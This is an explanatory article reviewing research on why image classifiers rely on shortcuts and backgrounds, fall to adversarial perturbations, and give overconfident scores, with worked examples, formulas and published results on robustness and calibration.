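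Four people tried to label 100 of the reduced pictures, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. On average they labelled 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for people who see the whole picture. Carter and colleagues think colour helped the participants somewhat, since a few blue pixels suggest an airplane, a ship or a bird. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of a picture that mean nothing to a person.

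On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of a picture's pixels to stay at least 90% confident. The pixels that were enough were often near the edges of the picture. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

However, a subset of pixels can be enough to produce a label without being what the network used to label the whole picture. One picture can have several such subsets, and two versions of the search found different ones. The experiment shows that these networks can be confident without a recognizable object, but not that they ignore the object when it is there.

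Carter and colleagues also claim that the sparse pixels are "valid statistical patterns" of the benchmark. To support this, they trained new networks only on the reduced pictures and tested them on other reduced pictures, where accuracy was 92% to 95%. These figures may overstate how much information the pixels carry about the class. The search chose pixels that supported the first network's label, which was usually correct, so the arrangement of the remaining pixels could itself reveal the answer. Pixels chosen at random can't reveal it in this way, yet networks trained on a random 5% of pixels still reached 50% to 54%, about five times the rate of guessing. Sparse pixels therefore do carry some information about the class.

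Networks with similar accuracy can also rely on different pixels, and the ordinary test doesn't reveal this difference. A second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different random start, was only 25.8% accurate on the first one's reduced pictures.

### Covering the object or the background

In *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) looked for correct labels that classifiers had based on something other than the object. They used metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs change as they should when inputs change, so testers don't need to know the right output in advance. For example, a program that computes sines should return opposite values for x and x + π, which a tester can check without knowing the sine of either.

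Tian and colleagues' first check covers the object with a flat colour, which should change the label or at least make the classifier less certain. They measure certainty as the gap between the two largest softmax values. Their second check keeps the object and covers everything else, which should leave the label unchanged. They ran each check in black, grey and white, and called a correct answer unreliable if it failed with at least two of the three colours.

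They tested 18 convolutional networks on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. The networks failed the first check on 0.6% to 2.0% of their correct answers. They failed the second on 8.8% (NASNetLarge, the most accurate network) to 18.8% (MobileNet, the least accurate). Three other networks, which had to name every kind of object in a picture, failed the second check on 24% to 35% of their correct answers.

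The first check is lenient. If a network outputs "mouse" with 99% confidence and still outputs "mouse" with 95% confidence after a grey box replaces the mouse, it usually passes because its confidence fell. But the check also raises false alarms. Two graduate students inspected a sample of failures and confirmed only 64%. Most of the others were false alarms because the picture contained a second object of the same class that the box didn't cover.

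The students confirmed 96% of the failures in the second check, but they checked only that the object was still visible and the rest was covered. This couldn't show whether the label changed because the network had lost its background evidence or because a large flat border is unlike anything in its training pictures. The second explanation is plausible for some failures, because when Tian and colleagues used 15 colours instead of three on one network, VGG16, the number of failures rose from 5,394 to 6,612. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reduces this problem by pasting objects onto real backgrounds. It compares accuracy when the new background comes from the same class with accuracy when the background is random. Both sets contain traces of the pasting, so the difference in accuracy is better evidence that a network uses the background.

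Unreliable answers also affect measured accuracy. If we count NASNetLarge's 3,634 failures of the second check as wrong, its accuracy falls from 82.7% to 75.4%, and MobileNet's falls from 70.3% to 57.1%. Tian and colleagues instead applied the check to wrong answers as well and removed every picture that failed it, which raised accuracy by 8.8 points on average. Accuracy rose because the networks had mislabelled more than half of the removed pictures. Many of these pictures probably contained small objects. NASNetLarge's answers failed the check more often when the object filled less of the picture.

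The networks in both studies are older than today's large pretrained models, but the background still matters in newer ones. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) found that background patches outranked the bird in every Waterbirds group. The order was reversed on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognize hair colour and the misleading feature is gender. Covering the background wouldn't remove gender from the image, so a classifier that relied on gender could pass both of Tian and colleagues' checks.

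Researchers can also blame the background too readily. They had attributed CLIP's errors on the CounterAnimals benchmark mainly to backgrounds, but *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes them to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar classes.

### When is the background fair evidence?

A classifier that always ignored the background would lose useful evidence, such as the sand around a distant animal. *Noise or Signal* found that networks can correctly classify many pictures from the background alone.

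We can calculate how much weight the background deserves in the example where 95% of birds appear against their usual background. If the two kinds of bird are equally common, a land background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. Suppose a clearly visible bird has features that favour "waterbird" by 99 to 1, and that for a given kind of bird these features don't depend on the background. The combined odds are then 99 to 19 in favour of "waterbird", so the land background lowers its probability from 99% to 84% but doesn't change the label. If the bird is distant and its features favour "waterbird" by only 4 to 1, the combined odds are 4 to 19, and "landbird" is the better answer.

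On distant birds like this one, a classifier that uses only the bird is right 80% of the time, and one that combines the bird and the background is right 95% of the time. If both kinds of bird were equally common on both backgrounds, the bird-only classifier would still be right on 80% of distant birds, but the combined one would fall to 50%. On clear birds, both classifiers are right 99% of the time in either setting.

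Relying on the background is therefore a fault where the usual pairing of bird and background is weaker than in training, and it is a fault anywhere if it makes the network misclassify a clearly visible bird. The ordinary network's failures on Waterbirds seem to include clearly visible birds. Group DRO reduced the error rate in the worst group from 40% to 15% with the same network design and pictures, and average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, so unclear birds can't explain all of the ordinary network's errors in that group.

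Sometimes the context in an image does predict the correct label but is still a poor basis for the answer. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that did well on its benchmark but based its decisions on whether a ruler appeared in the picture. Dermatologists had put rulers next to spots they already suspected, so the ruler really was evidence of cancer. If a dermatologist uses this classifier for a second opinion, a high score may only reflect the suspicion that led someone to place the ruler. A patient who photographs a spot before seeing a doctor won't have a ruler in the picture, so the score may be low even if the spot is cancerous.

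## How can a picture that looks ordinary cause a wrong answer?

Some pictures that a classifier mislabels show no visible reason for the mistake, unlike a cow on sand, where a tester can guess that the unusual setting caused it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda by an amount too small to see. GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. An alarm with a confidence threshold between those two values would have flagged the right answer and accepted the wrong one.

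### How much may the picture change?

To study such pictures, researchers need a rule for which changes count as small. The most common rule sets a bound, written ε (epsilon), on how far any single number in the picture may move. If x is the original picture and x′ the altered one, the rule is

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Digital pictures usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A common bound on the change to each value is 8/255, or about 0.031, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the picture at once.

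*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) also uses two other measures, the number of altered pixels and the Euclidean distance between the pictures. Carlini and Wagner note that no measure matches human perception perfectly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can change pixel values near a sharp edge by 100 or more. Conversely, a change within the bound could erase a very faint object. The bound is a substitute for a person's judgement that the correct label hasn't changed, and at 8/255 it usually works well.

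### Small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the panda's new label by starting with the simplest classifier, a single weighted sum. Suppose there are two classes and the sum gives the log-odds for the correct one. An attacker who knows the weights can lower every pixel value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative weight, each by ε. All of these changes push the log-odds down. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

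$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon\,|w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

The bound limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, so the shift can grow with the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.002 and the unaltered picture gives log-odds of 5 for the correct class.

| Change to each value | Log-odds for the correct class | Answer and confidence |
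|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | right, 99.3% |
| 8/255, random directions | typically within about 0.02 of 5 | right, 99.3% |
| 4/255, aligned with the weights | 0.28 | right, 56.9% |
| 5/255, aligned | −0.90 | wrong, 71.2% |
| 8/255, aligned | −4.44 | wrong, 98.8% |

Random changes barely matter because about half of them raise the log-odds and half lower them, so they mostly cancel. The remaining shift typically grows with the square root of n, which is about 388, so it is 388 × 0.002 × 8/255, or 0.02. The aligned changes shift the log-odds by 9.4, which is 388 times as much. Testing this picture with random noise would miss the weakness, because the label would practically never change and the score would stay at 99.3%.

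The confidence score also falls and then rises again as the attack gets stronger. At a strength of 4/255, the answer is still right, but an alarm that flags scores below 90% would flag it. At 8/255, the answer is wrong, but its score would pass even a 97% threshold.

Invisible changes can outweigh a whole animal because the animal's evidence is a small difference between two large sums. If the pixel values average 0.5, each contributes about 0.001 to the log-odds in one direction or the other, which makes about 150 in total across both directions. Log-odds of 5 mean that the two directions differ by only about 3% of that total, and the attacker only has to reverse that difference.

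The argument depends on the weights staying the same size as pictures get larger. If classifiers with more inputs have smaller weights, the shift grows more slowly than n.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

A deep network doesn't have one fixed weight for each pixel value. Its closest equivalent is the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each value in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead:

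$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \,\text{loss})$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the panda example. It needs one gradient and one step. It finds the worst change that the bound allows for a two-class weighted sum, but only approximates that change for a deep network.

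Even this crude attack worked well on the networks of 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a bound of 0.25, which leaves the nearly black-and-white digits readable. A one-layer softmax classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network mislabelled fewer, 89.4%, but its average confidence in the wrong labels was 97.6%. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87% of the altered pictures and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

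The gradient describes the network only near the current picture, so it can be inaccurate by the end of a large step. Iterated attacks take many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and moving any value that has left the bound back inside it. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran 100 such steps against a ResNet-50 that was 94.1% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 66.5% at a bound of 1/255, to 3.7% at 3/255 and to 0.7% at 8/255. Their attack aimed for a particular wrong label each time, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

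### Choosing how confident the mistake should be

Carlini and Wagner turned the search around. Instead of fixing a bound and making the answer as wrong as possible, their attack looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimizes

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where the z values are the logits for x′. The constant c sets how much a wrong label is worth compared with a small change, and the attack searches for a small c that still succeeds.

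Suppose the target for the earlier picture, with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, is "dog". At the start, f is 4 − 2 = 2. As the dog logit catches up, f falls, and it reaches 0 when dog ties with the best other class. If κ (kappa) is 0, f can't fall any further, so the attack gains nothing by raising the dog logit more. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that the resulting pictures lie close to the boundary between two labels, so their top softmax value is about 50% or lower. If κ is 5, f keeps falling until dog leads every other class by 5. With three classes, this guarantees a softmax value of at least 98.7% for "dog".

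κ sets the margin between the top class's score and the next-highest score, before softmax. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 5 guarantees a softmax value of only 12.9%, because in the worst case all 999 other classes are tied for second. The attacker can ask for a larger margin, but this requires a larger change to the picture. An attacker who knows an alarm's threshold can therefore choose a margin to try to get past it.

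The attack uses logits because softmax values hardly respond to small changes in the picture when the network is very confident in the right label. For an objective based on softmax values, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient on MNIST of about one millionth near the original picture, compared with a half at the nearest adversarial example. When they chose target labels at random, the attack found adversarial examples at an average Euclidean distance of 3.47 with the logit objective and 4.35 with cross-entropy. On ImageNet, they could make the Inception v3 network mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, a change of one level out of 255.

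### What the attacker needs to see

These attacks require access to the whole network so that the attacker can calculate gradients. An attacker who sees only the scores can estimate the gradients by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. For a picture with 150,528 values, changing one value at a time would take more than 150,000 queries to estimate a single gradient, so practical attacks change many values at once in random patterns, which gives a rougher estimate.

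An attacker who sees only labels can start with an image that already gets the wrong label. For example, the attacker can take a photograph that the classifier labels "gibbon" and blend it step by step towards the panda photograph, keeping only the steps that leave the label unchanged. The result can end up very close to the panda photograph. Hiding a service's scores therefore slows attacks but does not remove the adversarial examples, and the same is true when a network's gradients are useless to an attacker.

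Some attackers train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting pictures on the target without querying it. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this transfer on MNIST with an ordinary network and one trained to resist their attack. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the resistant one, and those made for the resistant network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one.

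### Photographs that nobody altered

A person with enough photographs to choose from can simply pick those that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues did this systematically in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) and published 7,500 photographs as ImageNet-A.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" describes a test set of ordinary photographs that image classifiers get wrong. The researchers chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that any mistake would be serious, such as mistaking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, so that a few common ones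 wouldn't dominate, and picked clear photographs of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Removing those the networks got right left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final set has 80.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, although ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% on normal pictures of the same classes. The selection kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, so a low score for that design is expected. The low scores of other designs are more informative. A DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and DeiT-base, an early vision transformer and the best model Hendrycks and colleagues describe, scored 28.2%. Training ResNet-50 on ten times as much labelled data raised its score to only 11.4%.

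Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks used several familiar shortcuts on the candidate images. The networks labelled some photographs "hummingbird" because they showed a feeder, and others "shovel" because they showed snow. The label for a swimming alligator changed from frame to frame between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

These accuracies are out of date. CLIP reached about 77% on ImageNet-A in 2021 without training on ImageNet, and CoCa, a larger model that also learned from captions, reached about 90% in 2022, which matches the estimate for people. However, nobody selected the photographs to defeat those models. If someone repeated the procedure with a current model as the filter, that model would score close to zero on the new set by construction. The number of photographs needed to fill the set would be more informative. For the dragonflies, the ResNet-50 filter kept 11%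 of the downloaded photographs, although some of those may have been mislabelled or unclear.

### When the object changes and the output doesn't

A classifier can also keep the same label when the object changes. In the cow and camel example, the faulty rule s + 4b gave the cow in front of a white wall log-odds of 1. A camel on patchy grass, with s = −1 and b = 0.5, also gets log-odds of 1, so the output is "cow" at 73.1% for both animals.

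Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that this happens in real networks. They built a reversible network, which turns a picture's values into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. The network uses only 1,000 of those numbers, as the logits for ImageNet's classes. For a picture with 150,528 values, the other 149,528 numbers have no influence on the label or the scores.

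The researchers then combined the logits from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. Each resulting picture looked like the one that had supplied the ignored numbers, but its 1,000 logits were exactly those of the other picture, so no alarm based on outputs could distinguish it from that other picture.

The network classified ImageNet pictures about as well as ResNet-18, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same failure in a ResNet-152, which can't run backwards, by using gradients to adjust one picture until its logits nearly matched those of another. Ordinary photographs probably seldom combine logits and ignored numbers in this way, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how often the failure occurs by accident.

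High test accuracy does not prevent these errors. In an artificial task with 100 measurements per example, a network had to tell whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. It was right every time, but Jacobsen and colleagues could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. They attribute much of the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which gives the network no reason to use other features once a few are enough to predict the labels. Their remedy adds a penalty when the numbers the network ignores can also predict the class.

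Training a network to resist small changes can make this failure worse. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class but leave the output the same. Some of these changes were within the size limit used in training. A network trained to keep its label under every change within that limit will also keep it when one of those changes alters the object.

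### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like a weighted sum. The success of the one-step attack supports this, since a single gradient would be a poor guide to a strongly curved function. In further support, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, as they moved in a straight line from an original picture to its adversarial version.

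However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts the strict form of the explanation. A ReLU network divides the space of possible pictures into many regions, and within each region its logits are exact weighted sums of the pixel values. If the explanation held strictly, a picture and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. In the experiments they lay in different regions, and a line in the attack direction typically crossed more regions than a line in a random direction.

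The two results are compatible, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. So small changes can add up in a deep network much as they do in a weighted sum, even though the network isn't linear around the picture. Linearity doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people can't see.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't use

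Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that the invisible patterns help. They define a feature as any number calculated from a picture. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is non-robust if an attacker who stays within the bound can reverse that agreement:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

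If the weighted sum with 150,528 inputs averages 5 in favour of the correct class, it is one such feature, because an attacker can lower that average to −4.4. They argue that ordinary training rewards useful features of this kind as readily as any others.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with labels that looked wrong. They altered each CIFAR-10 training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then used that class as the picture's label. A picture labelled "ship" might still look like a dog to a person. When tested on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels, the new network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the normal collection and 10% for guessing.

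The network couldn't have learned much from the visible objects, because the labels were almost unrelated to them. A stricter version rules out any help from them by giving every picture of one class the same wrong label. All dogs, for example, became "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would call the test dogs frogs and score close to zero. The new network still reached 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns in the alterations that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

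This account also fits the finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures probably learn similar patterns. Like the sparse pixels in Carter and colleagues' work, these patterns also predict the class in ordinary test pictures, so testing on those pictures can't reveal that a network relies on them.

### How much do the invisible patterns explain?

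Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial examples fit the account given by Ilyas and colleagues, who don't claim that it covers all of them. For each network under attack, Crawford's team trained four more that differed only in their random starting point. If an alteration changes a pattern that really predicts the class, the other four networks should respond to it too. If they hardly respond, the alteration has probably exploited a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

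Crawford and colleagues counted an example as a likely bug if the four networks' outputs moved by less than a tenth of the usual distance between unaltered pictures of the two classes. By this measure, 64.3% of successful attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 used bugs at a bound of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The cut-off is arbitrary, and they think there is a continuous range between the two kinds, but the trend is so steep that another cut-off would hardly change the conclusion. Very small changes often exploit the network's own quirks, while nearly all successful attacks on this network at the usual bound of 8/255 used patterns that other networks share.

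The two kinds also behave differently. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that affected one network but not the other four. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 85.7% of these went back to their original label, compared with 4.5% of examples from an ordinary attack. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with these single-network examples, the new networks reached only 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Comparing several networks could therefore expose a quirk in one of them, but would be much less effective against patterns they all use.

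Researchers disagree about how far the shared patterns reflect real features of objects. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of features that people do use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of the collection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), however, finds that methods that learn from pictures without labels gain little from the patterns, although they should be able to use them if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features. The patterns may therefore be useful mainly for predicting labels, which would make them more like shortcuts than knowledge of the object.

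### How robust are current classifiers?

The most successful defence is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the altered pictures correctly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, this cut the error rate against a one-step attack to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Networks trained with random noise instead mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial digits, about as many as a network without any defence.

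Crawford and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under their 100-step attack. One network was trained in the ordinary way on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ilyas and colleagues had introduced this method of rebuilding pictures.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Bound 3/255 | Bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
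| Ordinary, on rebuilt pictures | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Removing many of the non-robust features from the training pictures helps a lot at 3/255, which supports Ilyas and colleagues' account and is hard to explain by linearity alone. At 8/255 the benefit almost disappears. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on rebuilt pictures had gone back to using non-robust features, so changing the pictures isn't enough to stop a network from learning them.

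Researchers compare networks using RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A model from 2019 kept 59.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 186 models from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 reached 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered pictures, so AutoAttack turned about one in five of its correct answers into mistakes. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because a stronger attack might find adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

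On ImageNet, the usual bound is half as large, 4/255, but the results are worse. The 30 models in Bunzel's survey averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack and 73.1% on unaltered pictures. Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than networks of the same design with ordinary training, and the gap on CIFAR-10 was 7.6 points. Resistance to small changes doesn't carry over to difficult photographs either. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network on ImageNet-A, and it scored 1.68%, slightly below the 2.17% of their ordinary ResNet-50.

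## Why can the score be high when the answer is wrong?

An attacker can deliberately raise the score of a wrong answer, but classifiers also give wrong answers high scores without an attack. This is partly because rounding can make very different margins all appear as 100%. Training also keeps increasing the margins, and softmax cannot indicate that a picture shows none of the known classes. Finally, even an accurate confidence of 99% applies to a large group of answers, some of which can be wrong.

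### Different margins, same score

With two classes, a margin of m gives the top class a softmax value of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A margin of 10 leaves the other class a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and a margin of 30 leaves it about 1 in 11 trillion. Rounded to one decimal place, the top class's score is 100.0% in both cases. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000006 to 1 gives exactly 1, so softmax saturates at a margin of about 16.6, and the computed value for the top class is exactly 1 for every larger margin.

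An alarm that uses the top softmax value can't rank saturated answers, because they are all tied. The runner-up's softmax value retains some of the lost information. At a margin of 30 it is about 10⁻¹³, well within the range of a 32-bit number, so its logarithm still gives the margin. The loss of information seems to matter little on ordinary pictures. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for correcting a classifier's confidence on 28 combinations of vision model and dataset. Methods that used the logarithms of the softmax values never did significantly worse than the same methods with the raw logits.

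Adversarial pictures can have much larger logits than ordinary ones. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) started with a photograph of an arctic fox that a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with 99% confidence. They altered it repeatedly to raise the logit for "radio", keeping the pixel values valid but setting no limit on how far they moved. This produced three versions with radio logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, and the stated confidence was 1 for all three. Across the whole ImageNet validation set, the largest logit for any class was about 52 and the largest for "radio" was about 23, so all three versions had abnormally large logits. An alarm could therefore check the logits, but an attacker who knows about it can stop before they grow that large.

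In a second experiment, Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two wrong classes together. The original photograph was of an apple, which the network labelled with 95% confidence. The altered pictures had higher logits but lower confidence. The researchers attribute this partly to limited decimal precision, but it would happen in exact arithmetic too, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. When they attacked a VGG-16 network this way, its confidence stayed near 60% while a growing share of the pictures also fooled a ResNet-50. An alarm for confidence below 90% would flag these pictures, but an operator might mistake a strong attack for an ordinary borderline case.

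Saturation can make a barely certain error and an extreme one look alike, but it doesn't explain why a wrong answer has a large margin.

### Training keeps widening the margins

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the network labels its training images correctly, so training keeps widening the margin between the highest logit and the others. The same weights produce the logits for new images, so the margin usually grows there too, including on images the network gets wrong.

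Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 on every picture. It labels all of its training pictures and 95% of new ones correctly. Further training then doubles all its logits.

| | Margin 4 | Margin 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 98.2% | 99.97% |
| Average loss on training pictures | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Average loss on new pictures | 0.218 | 0.400 |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 95% | 95% |

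The training program measures only the loss on training pictures, which falls by 98%. On new pictures the loss almost doubles, because the loss for each confident mistake rises from about 4 to about 8.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Late in training, the network's loss on test pictures got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore also choose one with worse probabilities. The network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the two nearly matched in an older five-layer design.

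Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, and that a stronger penalty on large weights reduced overconfidence. Overconfidence kept falling as the penalty rose well past the value that gave the best accuracy. They say they can't claim causality, but the results fit the explanation. A larger network can fit its training pictures more easily and can then improve only its margins, while a penalty on large weights discourages large logits.

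Developers can also change which outputs give the lowest loss. One of the methods that Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* is label smoothing, which trains the classifier towards slightly less than 100% for the labelled class. With ten classes and their setting of 5%, the target is 95.5% for the labelled class and 0.5% for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(0.955/0.005), or about 5.3, and rises if the margin grows beyond that.

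### No answer for "none of these"

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to divide 100% among its ten classes even if the picture shows a house number, which is in none of them. It could give each class 10%, so the top score is high only if one logit is well above the others.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this is bound to happen in ReLU networks if the input is extreme enough. Take almost any input x and multiply all its values by a number α. As α grows, the top softmax value approaches 1:

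$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \; p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The proof uses the regions within which a ReLU network's logits are exact weighted sums of the inputs. These regions are convex, which means that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it. As α grows, the input moves outwards along a straight line, so it can't leave a region and later return. Because there are only finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them. In that last region, the logit of class k is

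$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the weights v_k and the constant a_k no longer change. The class with the largest product v_k · x pulls steadily ahead of all the others. If its lead over the only other class is 0.2α − 1, for example, its softmax value is 73% at α = 10, 99.3% at α = 30 and practically 100% at α = 100.

The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region. Hein and colleagues consider identical weights hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. "Almost any" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest product. The network may contain convolutions, pooling and other layers, as long as the whole calculation is a weighted sum within each region. The theorem doesn't cover transformers because they don't meet this condition.

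The proof that a ReLU network becomes almost certain as an input is scaled up assumes that the input can grow without limit, but pixel values can't exceed 1. To see whether the problem affects valid pictures, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1, and the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting pictures. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so these pictures are bright specks of colour without any object.

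The overconfidence comes from logits that keep growing as the input moves away from the training pictures, not from softmax itself. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, in which each training picture contributes less to the logits the farther it is from the input. In these networks, every logit approaches zero far from all the training pictures, so softmax gives all classes nearly the same value.

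They also tried to reduce this overconfidence by adding noise pictures to the training set. Their method searches near each noise picture for the version that gets the highest confidence from the network, then trains the network to give that version equal softmax values for all classes. The table shows the average top softmax value of two CIFAR-10 networks on different kinds of picture.

| Picture | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
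|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| Random noise, smoothed | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 11.2% |

The training corrected the network's overconfidence on noise and helped a lot on house numbers, without raising the error rate on CIFAR-10. It didn't help with classrooms or with the objects in CIFAR-100, which look more like the training pictures and which a user is more likely to submit by mistake. The theorem still applies to the new network, which became 99.9% confident when the noise was multiplied by a median factor of 45.

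### Pictures that show nothing recognisable

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for valid pictures that a classifier would score highly. Their program altered pictures at random and, for each class, kept the one that had received the highest confidence so far. One version started from noise and altered pixels independently. The other altered a small formula that calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

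For a network that reads handwritten digits, both kinds of search found pictures that looked nothing like digits but reached 99.99% confidence for every digit within 200 rounds. AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, was harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence for noise pictures was only 21.59%, although pictures for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%. Patterned pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

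Many of the patterned pictures contained features of the class the network assigned them. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, the confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition contributed to the score. The network apparently added up the evidence from each piece of stitching, whether or not the picture showed a ball.

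The search did worst on dogs and cats, which make up many of ImageNet's classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a picture with fragments of a dog raises the logits of several breeds at once, so softmax divides the probability among them. The network may also have been harder to fool about dogs and cats because it was trained on more images of them.

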